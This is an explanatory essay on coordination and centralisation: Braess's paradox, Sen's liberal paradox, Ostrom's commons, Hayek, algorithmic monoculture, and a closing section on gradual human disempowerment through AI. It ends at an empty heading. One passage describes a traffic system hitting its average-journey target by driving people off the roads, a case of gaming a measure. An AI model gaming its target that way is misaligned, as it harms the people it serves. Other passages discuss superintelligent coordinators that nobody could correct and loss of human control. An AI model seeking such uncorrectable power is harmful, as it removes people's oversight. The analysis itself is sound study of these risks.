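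A city can sometimes help its drivers by taking an option away. In an example that Braess published in 1968, drivers choose between two routes, each with one wide road that always takes 60 minutes and one narrow road like Pigou's. They divide equally, and each journey takes 90 minutes. The city then opens a link between the routes, which takes no time to cross and lets drivers use both narrow roads and neither wide one. The first drivers to do this take only 60 minutes, so everyone switches, both narrow roads fill up, and the journey takes 120 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back, because one full narrow road and one wide road also take 120 minutes. Closing the link would save every driver half an hour, and the city could do it without telling anyone which way to go.

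### Sen's liberal paradox

The drivers in these examples all want the same thing, and each would vote for the toll if she got her share of the revenue. The economist Amartya Sen found a conflict between liberty and unanimous agreement that a toll would not resolve. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he proved that no method of ranking social outcomes can always meet two modest demands. The first, liberalism, is that at least two people each have the final say over at least one personal matter. The second, the Pareto principle, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society must also rank the preferred outcome higher.

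Sen's example has two readers, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more to see Prude read it. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their full rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
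| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The proof takes three steps.

1. Whether Prude reads the book is Prude's business, and he prefers that nobody read it. Society must therefore rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
2. Whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's business, and he prefers to. Society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so society must rank them in that order.

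Econlib points out that the resulting ranking is a cycle. Nobody reading ranks above Prude reading, which ranks above Lewd reading, which ranks above nobody reading. Whichever outcome a planner picks, another ranks higher under the two demands together.

If an AI system made the decision instead, with instructions to maximise preference satisfaction, it might have Prude read the book or have nobody read it, depending on how strongly each man feels. It would never let Lewd read it, because both men would rather Prude read it. Yet Lewd does read it if each man decides for himself.

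The conflict arises because each reader cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would take the book, Prude would leave it, and the system would have no reason to intervene. Its designers could design it to ignore preferences about other people's lives. That would protect Lewd, but the system would also ignore a mother's wish that her grown son recover from an illness. The same problem can arise between two towns if each cares more about how the other treats its residents than about its own arrangements.

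### Replies to Sen

Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights, and sometimes have good reason to. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd will exercise his own right to read it, which Prude thinks is worse than reading it himself. So Prude does better by giving up his right not to read it, and he reads the book. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage in which the two also agree on this outcome.

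A system that maximises preferences respects Prude's right if it asks him to waive it and he agrees. If it instead hands him the book because it predicts that he would agree, he has lost the power to refuse, even if the prediction is correct. The bargain is also hard to enforce, because once Lewd has given up the book, Prude has good reason not to read it. The system could hold him to the bargain only by watching him read.

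Robert Nozick thought Sen was wrong to treat rights as a way of ranking outcomes. In his view, people first exercise their rights, which settles some matters, and society then chooses among the possibilities that remain. Once Prude has left the book alone and Lewd has read it, society has no choice left to make. A system built on this principle would need a list of matters it may not decide, and would satisfy people's preferences as far as possible on everything else. Its designers would have to accept that it will sometimes leave people with a result they all like less than another.

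Later theorists described a right as a set of permitted moves in a game. Prude and Lewd may each read the book or not, and their moves determine the outcome. Lewd again ends up with the book. This account adds to Nozick's view a distinction between a right to a move and a right to the outcome one would have chosen. Suppose the system correctly predicts that Lewd will pick up the book, so it delivers the book to him and removes his option of refusing it. He gets what he wanted, but the system has violated his right, much as the app that picked the perfect scarf took something from the husband.

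Gibbard lets rights lapse when they conflict with a unanimous preference. Nozick and the game theorists keep rights in force even when everyone would prefer a different outcome. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that rights and the Pareto principle can still clash when the theory allows each person to understand the same events differently, which some had hoped might ease the conflict.

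On the last two views, the outcome has the same structure as Pigou's roads, in that each man acts within his rights and both would prefer something else. Most people want the council to step in on the roads, but many would rather put up with the worse result in the case of the book, probably because the two kinds of choice differ. A commuter's route has little to do with how she wants to live, and it affects thousands of others. This supports coordinating traffic much more than it supports a system that manages what people read.

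### The argument for a global coordinator

Some writers think that the traffic problem, on a larger scale, threatens nearly everything people value. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) asks what keeps a system going when everybody in it hates it. His answer is incentives that nobody chose and nobody can change alone, which he calls Moloch, after the demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

In one of Scott Alexander's examples, a lake has 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so when all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the owners run one, each earns $700. Then one owner, Steve, switches his off and earns $999 while the others earn $699, so they begin to copy him. By the time 400 filters are off, Steve earns only $600, less than when everyone was filtering,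 and those who still filter earn $300. The owners sign a pact, but each would earn the most by breaking it while everyone else kept to it.

Alexander generalises from cases like this. Where competition is fierce, people can sometimes gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who refuse lose to those who accept, and once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead any more. Countries buy missiles they hope never to fire because their neighbours have them. Families take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools, though the schools have no more places than before. Alexander fears that competition will eventually eliminate art, leisure and love. He concludes that people can save these things only by putting something that shares their values above all competition, and he hopes superintelligent AI can fill that role.

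The philosopher Nick Bostrom's more general term for such an arrangement is a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve problems that a world of independent powers might never solve, including arms races and a scramble to colonise space that used up the resources there. A singleton need not manage daily life. A machine might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly noticed it, and leave them to pursue different goals.

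Alexander's argument depends on how selfish and how desperate the competitors are. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that he seems to assume completely selfish people, and that niceness can win if they are only 95 percent selfish. This seems too optimistic in the fish farm example, if it means that each owner cares slightly about the others' money. Steve gains $299 by switching off his filter, which costs the other owners $999 in total. If he valued each dollar of theirs at five cents, he would count their loss as about $50 and still switch the filter off. He would have to value each dollar at about 30 cents to keep it on.

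A little public spirit can achieve much more if it leads the owners to pay for enforcement. For $1 a month each, they could hire a part-time inspector with the power to fine anyone $300 for running without a filter. Steve would then lose a dollar by cheating. The inspector needs authority over the lake, but not over other lakes or what the owners do at home. Similarly, a city doesn't need a world government to charge for its roads, or to end the bidding for houses near good schools by allocating school places by lottery. Alexander's argument supports an authority that covers the same area as the problem, and only a few problems are global.

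Bostrom's definition of a singleton is also broad. It includes a moral code that spreads everywhere, enforces itself and coordinates what people do. Saying that the world needs a singleton is therefore close to saying that it needs some way to coordinate, which gives little reason to choose a machine or any other particular coordinator.

Bostrom acknowledges the dangers of a singleton. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals may overtake it, its people can emigrate, and reformers can copy better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbours, and surveillance might make it permanent. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies to reduce this risk. That is sensible, but people would depend on the singleton's willingness to do it.

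A coordinator may itself face competition. Kings have had to please generals and officials who could replace them, and the company running a city's AI system has to please its investors. If nobody could replace a superintelligent machine, it might be free of such pressures, but nobody could correct it either.

### Ostrom and the commons

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent decades studying people who share a resource that any of them could ruin. Many economists expected such people to overuse it unless a government took charge or somebody divided it into private property. Ostrom found many cases in which the users had made their own lasting rules.

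In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Fishermen at Alanya in Turkey had been fighting over the best places to fish, so they listed the locations, drew lots for them at the start of the season, and moved along by one place each day to give everyone a turn at the good ones. This system needed no central forecast of where the fish would be. It also needed hardly any policing, because the fisherman whose turn it was would soon find anyone who had stayed too long at a good spot.

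Laboratory experiments support these cases. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reports that participants who could simply talk to one another took less from a shared resource and earned more in total, even though standard game theory predicts that talk will make no difference. She adds that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always do better than users at managing such resources. Her claim leaves room for cases in which governments do better.

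Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* proposed eight design principles. According to Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change* (2014), she found them consistently in commons that people managed sustainably together. In plain terms, they are:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
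3. Most of those who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. Outside governments let the users make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, local bodies sit within larger ones.

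The fish farmers could meet all of these conditions. They know who is on the lake, they can test the water, and they can fine repeat offenders more heavily than first offenders. Alexander's pact fails because it has no monitors or penalties.

Trust explains much of why such arrangements work. Mongabay reports that Ostrom told journalists people cooperate readily when they trust others, including officials, to do their part, and that without trust even heavy threats achieve little. If she is right, a system that reroutes drivers without explanation may need penalties to get the cooperation they would give more readily to a rule they had helped to make. But the principles came from comparing existing communities, so it is hard to tell how far they cause success. Communities whose members already trust one another may find it easier to adopt them.

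### Where users cannot govern themselves

City traffic fails several of Ostrom's conditions. The people on the roads include visitors and delivery drivers, who change every day, can't meet to agree on rules, and wouldn't recognise a cheat. Residents of a single street can govern their own parking much more easily. But if they close the street to through traffic, the cars may go down the next one, whose residents had no vote. A citywide body then has to settle the dispute, as the eighth principle allows, but it can still leave parking to the residents of each street.

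Clear boundaries can also protect insiders at the expense of everyone else. A village may keep its pasture in good condition by refusing to let newcomers graze any cows. Many of the people who lose most from a warming climate are not yet born, so they cannot help make or enforce the rules. Even among existing users, the rules may be stable because a few rich families wrote them and the others cannot afford to leave.

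Arms races meet some of the conditions better than traffic does, because there are few governments and they know one another, but they fail on monitoring and penalties. Small fines for a first offence are useless if the first offence is a surprise attack that destroys the other side. No outside authority can make a government accept rules it rejects, as the weapons talks in Geneva showed. Bostrom's case for a coordinator is much stronger here than for roads or schools, although the coordinator's job could be narrow. Inspectors under existing arms treaties have counted missiles without governing anything else. Autonomous weapons are harder to inspect, because a drone that needs a human operator may look exactly like one whose software lets it attack alone.

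## What is lost when one system decides for everyone

A system that decided services, prices and work for everyone would have to know what millions of people want and what they could do instead. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could know this. If he was right, global optimisation has a serious problem even apart from its effect on freedom, because nobody can choose the best plan for a whole society without the facts it depends on.

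### Hayek on knowledge that nobody has in full

Hayek wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) in answer to economists who thought a planning board could run an economy. He granted that if one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. But he argued that different people know different facts, and that what they know is incomplete and often contradictory. Experts may well have most of the scientific knowledge, but they lack what Hayek calls knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamer is about to sail half empty. He thought a shipper who knows this and fills the space is as useful to society as someone who knows a better technique.

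The statistics available to planners leave out local details, because a statistician has to treat things as alike to count them. A table of forty vacant flats leaves out the damp bedroom in one of them, which may decide whether a family with an asthmatic child can live there. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot".

That man also has to fit his plans to everyone else's, and Hayek thought prices gave him enough information to do so. In his example, tin becomes scarce, either because a source of supply has gone or because someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and people who use tin buy less or switch to substitutes. Users of the substitutes then adjust too, though hardly any of them know what happened. (Prices work less well when they leave out harm to others, such as the fish farmers' waste.)

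A central system might fail for several reasons, which Hayek's readers often treat as one. It might have the facts but be unable to compute the best plan in time. It might be unable to collect the facts, sometimes because the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words, as when a baker can tell by touch that dough is ready. Or the facts might not exist until people choose. A woman who has never been to a night market cannot tell a planner how often she would go. She and the stallholders find out when somebody opens one. Hayek comes close to this point at the end of his essay, where he writes that people need a process for constantly communicating and acquiring knowledge, but he never quite says that some of the facts do not exist until people act.

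### Oskar Lange's computer

The dispute had begun in 1920, when Ludwig von Mises argued that factories and machines would have no real market prices unless people owned them privately, and that planners could not allocate them efficiently without such prices. Hayek and Lionel Robbins also objected that nobody could in practice solve the thousands of equations that described an economy. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price during a shortage and lowering it during a surplus.

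In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Oskar Lange argued that computers had removed this objection. He said a machine could solve the equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. But he accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check the computer's forecasts against actual markets.

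Computers are now far more powerful, so the limit on computation matters less than it did. But the equations also need figures for what people would buy at each price and what each factory could make, and faster computers do not supply those figures.

One of Oskar Lange's own examples also weakens his case for planning. He argued that current prices are a poor guide to long-term investment because investment creates new wants, as the television industry created the demand for television sets. If so, there was no data on that demand until somebody built the industry, and a planner's computer would have lacked it just as the market did. The planner would have had to guess, as entrepreneurs do, but many entrepreneurs can try different guesses at once, while a single plan commits everyone's resources to one guess.

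### What AI does to Hayek's argument

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI removes much of the reason for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. AI can turn local knowledge into records that a company can copy and move, and it lets headquarters process far more of them. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now work that out from its sales data.

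Their model compares a chain whose headquarters owns the local businesses with one whose managers own them. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she would still benefit if she fell out with the chain. A headquarters that owns every café can make their decisions fit together. The model uses λ for the number by which this coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α for the share of that effort's uncoordinated value she could get without headquarters. Suppose there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. Central ownership then produces more value in total whenever

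λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 11 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.7 if headquarters can keep track of only five cafés. If AI lets it keep track of all 11, λ need only exceed 1.24. (Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, but the formula does not guarantee it.)

All this assumes that headquarters can acquire the managers' knowledge. If it cannot, then under the same model it is better for the managers to own their cafés, as Hayek would expect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI handles rare cases and unusual preferences less well, that contracts cannot cover everything that might happen, and that people may want humans to make some decisions anyway. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

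Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies as early evidence. In the 1980s the company used software to direct its stores from headquarters, including when staff mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. This shows that central control of local detail is feasible, but a cookie chain is an easy case because it sells a short list of familiar products and can check its forecasts against each day's sales. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growing concentration of American retailing, which fits their prediction but does not show that large chains make better decisions for the towns they serve.

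AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters has tacit knowledge of its own, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while its manual already sets out many local routines. With AI, a restaurant owner might do the forecasting and stock control that once required a large company, and no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Knowledge moving to the centre and knowledge moving away from it both seem possible, and which prevails will depend partly on who can get access to the best systems.

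AI most weakens Hayek's claim about computation. It also weakens his claim that a centre cannot collect local facts, since a system can read a full description of each of the forty flats instead of a total, and can learn some tacit skills from recordings of people at work. It helps much less with facts that people create by choosing. Suppose the city's system has learned from ten years of applications which schools parents prefer, and starts allocating places without asking them. It might do well in its first year. But parents would no longer apply, so when a bilingual school opened, the system would have no record of how they responded to it. It could send them a survey, but parents filling in a survey probably won't visit schools and question the neighbours, as they would if they had to choose.

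*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models how AI advice could erode a community's shared knowledge. When people work things out for themselves, they learn about their own situation and also add a little to what their community knows. Good decisions need both kinds of knowledge. AI agents that give personalised recommendations replace some of this effort, so people add less to shared knowledge, which collapses in some versions of the model. This result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that such a collapse is happening. But the model shows how each person could be right to take the advice even though everyone ends up with less to learn from.

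### Scott's forest

The political scientist James Scott studied what happens when states replace local arrangements with ones that officials can measure. He used the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill that people acquire by working with particular materials in a particular place, much of which they could not write down.

In his best-known case, foresters in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from timber, so they replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-age spruce, which were easy to count and cut. Villagers had used the old forest for grazing, firewood, food and medicines, none of which appeared in the foresters' tables. The first spruce grew so well that other countries copied the method. Later plantings did worse because the first had used up the nutrients the old forest left in the soil, and because storms and pests damaged the spruce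 forests more easily.

The villagers knew about uses that the foresters had ignored, but they probably couldn't have explained what kept the soil fertile. The case is better evidence for caution about clearing away something that works than for the wisdom of local people. They can also keep up a harmful practice for generations. An AI system with soil sensors might have detected the decline sooner, but somebody would first have had to think of measuring the soil. A system that learns from results also learns slowly when a crop takes eighty years to grow.

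### Two towns and one level of service

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates set out an argument for local decision-making that does not rely on tacit knowledge. *Optimal fiscal federalism* explains that, in his approach, central governments provide the same service everywhere, which suits some places badly, while local governments ignore the effects of their decisions on their neighbours. Under his decentralisation theorem, letting each place choose its own level of service is at least as good as any uniform level if there are no such effects on neighbours and the centre cannot provide the service more cheaply.

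Suppose a quiet town wants 2 buses an hour and a busy town wants 6, and each town's loss is the square of the difference between what it gets and what it wants. If both must get the same number, *u*, their total loss is (*u* − 2)² + (*u* − 6)², which is lowest when *u* is 4. Each town then loses 4, for a total of 8. If the towns choose for themselves, this loss disappears. A central decision is therefore better only if it prevents spillovers that would cause a loss greater than 8, for example if the busy town's commuters could not get home through the quiet one. The loss from uniformity grows quickly as preferences diverge. If the busy town wanted 10 buses, the best uniform level would be 6 and the total loss would be 32.

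A system that can tailor its policy to each town gives the quiet town 2 buses and the busy town 6. The theorem then provides no reason to let the towns decide. Oates (1999), in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism*, accepted that a benevolent planner with perfect information could do this, making decentralisation unnecessary. That concession mattered little when no government had anything like perfect information, but it matters more with AI.

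The system could also deal with spillovers. Left alone, the quiet town would run only two buses, but suppose each extra bus there is worth 2 to the busy town. A third bus would cost the quiet town 1, for a net gain of 1. A fourth would cost it another 3, so the system would stop at three. The busy town could get the same result by paying its neighbour between 1 and 2 for the third bus, but such bargains are much harder to strike among two hundred towns.

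There is still some case for local decision, though it no longer rests on the theorem. Somebody has to find out that the towns want 2 and 6. Residents may not know this until they have argued about what the buses would cost and what else the money could buy. They may also have reason to mislead the system. A town that wants 6 has an incentive to ask for 8 if national taxpayers pay for the buses, but not if it pays for them itself.

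Governments offer uniform services partly because they lack information, but also because many people think that citizens of the same country should get the same treatment. The quiet town might resent having a third as many buses, whatever its residents had said they wanted. Better software does not remove this second reason for uniformity.

The theorem also measures loss only by distance from the ideal, so the loss is the same whether a town chose its 6 buses or a system assigned them. But the town has local autonomy only if it made the choice. A town that was assigned 6 may have to accept 5 next year if someone changes the system's goals.

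### When every firm uses the same ranking

One system can tailor its results to different places, but they all still come from a single source of judgement. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its main model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own interviewer or software available to both. The software is more accurate, but firms that use it get the same ranking, with the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the software whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if both kept their interviewers.

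An invented example shows how this can happen. One of three applicants is excellent, and the other two are equally unsuitable. Each interviewer ranks the excellent applicant first 60 percent of the time, and the software does so 70 percent of the time. Otherwise, each is equally likely to rank her second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses its interviewer | Other firm uses the software |
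|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its interviewer | 44% | 40.5% |
| This firm uses the software | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The software is the better choice in both columns, so both firms use it, and each has a 42.5 percent chance of hiring her. If both had used interviewers, each would have had a 44 percent chance. The difference comes from cases in which the firm that hires first overlooks her. The other firm then has a 70 percent chance of hiring her if both use interviewers, because the second interviewer makes separate mistakes, but only a 50 percent chance if both use the software. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the effect to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down.

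The calculated losses are small. In one case with three firms, the average value of a hire, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.551 with the software and 0.552 with interviewers. In another, monoculture lowers the total by about 4 percent. Sometimes monoculture does no harm. In one standard model of ranking errors, a firm should use the most accurate ranking available. In a different model with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

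*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when each firm chooses a ranking of applicants for itself and none could gain by switching, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of rankings would give. This holds for any number of firms and rankings, provided that applicants have non-negative value and each ranking is at least as likely to put any two of them in the right order as in the wrong one. (The Kleinberg cited here is Robert; Raghavan's co-author is Jon.)

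The proof starts with the people firms would hire under the best choice of rankings. When firms choose their own rankings, firms earlier in the queue will already have hired some of these people. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the actual total is also at least half of it, because they were all hired. Otherwise, more than half of the best total comes from people who are still available when their firm's turn arrives. Each of these firms could have switched to the ranking it would use under the best choice and, on average, hired someone at least as good. Since no firm gains by switching, the actual total is again at least half of the best. The guarantee no longer holds if rankings can be systematically wrong, as they might be if every supplier trained its software on the same biased records.

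In the example with three applicants, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the software and the other to keep its interviewer. This gives a 91 percent chance that one of the firms hires the excellent applicant, compared with 88 percent with two interviewers and 85 percent when both use the software. Neither firm wants to be the one with the interviewer, but a central system that managed both firms' hiring could require this mix. Monoculture is therefore an argument against relying on one judgement, but not necessarily against having one coordinator. The coordinator's managers would have to keep paying an interviewer whose record, on its own, looked worse than the software's.

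### Failing together

Kleinberg and Raghavan use farming to illustrate a familiar risk of monoculture. If every field grows the same crop, one disease can destroy the whole harvest. They quote Citron and Pasquale's view that credit assessment went wrong in this way when the economy changed after lenders' methods had converged.

Suppose a hundred towns run separate traffic systems, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a serious fault. On average one town a year has a fault, and its neighbours can lend it engineers and ambulances. If all hundred share one equally reliable system, the average is the same, but about once a century every town has a fault at the same time and none can spare help for the others. The shared system does more damage overall if a fault does more harm when neighbouring towns have one too.

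For some dangers, one system is safer than many. If a leak from any laboratory could start an epidemic, a hundred independent laboratories that each have a 1 percent risk of a leak a year have a 63 percent chance of at least one leak that year, while a single laboratory has a 1 percent chance. Separate systems are safer when failures stay local and the systems are actually independent. A hundred towns that each freely buy the same software will fail together, just as they would if a ministry had imposed it.

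### Measures that become targets

A system that optimises needs something to measure. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for the more general point that a measure becomes less reliable when someone makes it a target. One cause is gaming. If a school's funding depends on its exam pass rate, the head teacher can raise the rate by discouraging weaker pupils from taking the exam.

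The measure can also fail without anyone cheating. Suppose a city has 90 car journeys of 25 minutes and 10 of 75 minutes, an average of 30, and its traffic system is told to lower the average. If the system makes long journeys so inconvenient that those 10 drivers stay at home, the average falls to 25. No one travels faster, and ten people have given up their jobs or stopped visiting family. A more capable system may be worse, because it searches more policies and so is more likely to find one that improves the measure without serving its purpose.

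Town councils also chase bad targets, so deciding locally does not prevent the problem. But if one town aims for short journeys and its neighbour aims for few complaints, comparing them may show what each has missed. If every town uses the same measure, people are less likely to notice what it misses. Designers could add measures, change them from time to time, and keep some that the system never optimises as a check on the rest. Even so, several measures can all miss the same thing. The Saxon foresters could have tracked a dozen statistics about timber without learning anything about mushrooms. For these precautions to help, somebody outside the system has to decide what the checks should be.

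### Experiments run from the centre

Towns that decide for themselves try different things, and others can copy what works. Economists call this "laboratory federalism", one of the topics Oates covers in his survey. If one system decides for everyone, these experiments may stop. A system that gives every town the policy it currently predicts to be best will never try one that looks slightly worse, even if its prediction is wrong.

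A central system can also run experiments, and arguably better ones. Towns that choose a lower speed limit may already have more careful drivers, so having fewer casualties than other towns wouldn't show that the limit works. A central system could assign the lower limit to fifty towns at random, leave the limit unchanged in fifty others and compare their casualties. It could also share the results at once. Towns left to themselves will probably experiment too little, because each bears all the harm if its experiment fails, while every town can copy it if it succeeds.

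This reply is convincing for speed limits, where the options are familiar, the results appear within a couple of years and nearly everyone agrees that fewer casualties are better. It is less convincing where nobody at the centre has thought of the best option. The fishermen of Alanya devised their rotation because they knew the fishing grounds and were tired of fighting over them. An AI system can propose thousands of policies, perhaps including that one, but it will use its own predictions to choose which to test. Independent towns test ideas that a central system would have rejected, and a few of those ideas turn out to be good, though most are bad.

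A central trial also judges every town by what the system measures. Residents who try a policy themselves may notice effects that nobody had planned to record, such as the neighbourhood's children playing in a street that has been closed to cars. Officials who impose a trial also treat people differently without asking them, whereas a town that votes to try something has asked its residents, or at least most of them.

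A central system can't easily test whether it should be in charge, because comparing its own policies with each other doesn't show how people would manage without it. It would have to leave some towns alone for years, let them spend their own money and make their own mistakes, and not step in when they seemed to be falling behind. Those towns would also need officials who still knew how to run local services, such as buses.

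## How control can be lost one handover at a time

A town that stopped running its own buses ten years ago may still have the legal right to take them back, but it will struggle to do so if nobody there can draw up a timetable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar could happen to humanity as a whole. People would hand over one task after another because machines do each one better or more cheaply, until people had little influence over the economy, culture or the state. This could happen without the sudden seizure of power found in most stories about AI taking control. No machine would have to plot against anyone, and each might do exactly what its owner asked.

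### Why institutions have needed people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible influence, because institutions stop working without human labour, taxes and cooperation. For example, a government that starves its workers soon collects less tax.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. The economy therefore consists largely of people producing things for other people. These figures show how much firms have depended on workers and customers, but not how firms would treat people they no longer needed, because no modern economy has run without workers.

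The evidence about states is a little more direct. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. "Rentier states", which live off oil or similar income, need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. But Norway has a great deal of oil and a stable democracy, probably because it was already a democracy when it found the oil in the late 1960s. Norway still taxes its people heavily, so it is an imperfect counterexample, but it suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the pressures that created them.

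Even a dictatorship needs guards, who may refuse orders. In November 1989, the officer in charge of a crossing in the Berlin Wall had no clear instructions and a crowd pressing against the gate, and he let people through. An automated gate would have stayed shut until someone with authority over it decided to open it.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always spread through people, so customs that ruin their followers tend to die out. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in nineteenth-century America and now have almost none. If AI systems produced and passed on most ideas, a harmful ideology might keep spreading even if it ruined its followers. Nobody has seen such a culture, so there is little evidence to test the claim against.

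### Why people would hand over the work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other work. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to do both, leaving people with few jobs to move to. Much of their argument depends on this prediction. They also present a simple model in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. If the model is right, a minister who waits for wages to fall before acting will act too late.

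Competition would speed up the change, as it did among the fish farmers who switched off their filters. A firm that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from military rivals. Training a worker takes years, but a firm can copy software and pay only to run it. Employers also pay social security contributions for workers but not for software. Students may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people and another reason to automate.

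Public bodies may do the same without intending harm. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments use AI that matches people across most mental work. Once such systems allocate resources, the time people spend deliberating looks like a wasteful delay, so institutions cut it. Sharma and colleagues add that people who rely on AI may produce work that no longer reflects their own values, yet still outcompete people who work without it.

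### How losses in one area spread

The economy, culture and the state can keep one another in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on one another can also do harm. If companies stop serving people, voters can elect a government that regulates them. However, tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway lawmakers and public attitudes, and AI companies have a similar reason to oppose rules that would reduce their profits.

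Using one system to repair another can also create a new dependence. Suppose AI does most of the work, and the state taxes the AI's owners and pays every resident £20,000 a year. Residents now depend on the government for income, while it no longer depends on their taxes. If the government cancels an election, residents can't threaten to strike, and it can threaten to withhold their payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because people are protected from economic harm only as long as the state supports them. The payments may still be a good idea, since residents with neither wages nor payments would be much worse off.

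People could stay wealthy under these arrangements while making fewer of the decisions that shape society. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing although these peoples have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain even food or energy, perhaps because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and electricity.

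### How sensible steps can add up to a bad result

Many handovers make sense on their own. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Someone who gives up driving because of that evidence has a good reason. But the benefit of a handover can depend on how many came before it.

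Suppose a council runs ten services and an AI system would save £2 million a year on each. If a system fails, officials from another service can step in, but only if the council still employs them. Automating two services therefore makes both less safe. Assume this costs the council an average of £0.5 million a year for every pair of automated services.

| Services automated | Savings (£m a year) | Pairs | Cost of lost backup (£m a year) | Net gain (£m a year) |
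|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 16 | 28 | 14 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 45 | 22.5 | −2.5 |

Any one of the ten handovers would save £2 million if it were the only one, but all ten together lose £2.5 million. The council does best if it stops at four or five. It will miss this if it compares each system only with the officials it would replace. That mistake is easy to make because consultants who assess the parking system have little reason to ask who still works in the parks department.

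A council that avoided this mistake might continue anyway if the harm fell mainly on other councils or future residents. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as an accumulation of local, often rational delegations. It defines humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. No office is in charge of that capacity, so it isn't any official's job to notice when another handover reduces it.

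### Why handovers are hard to reverse

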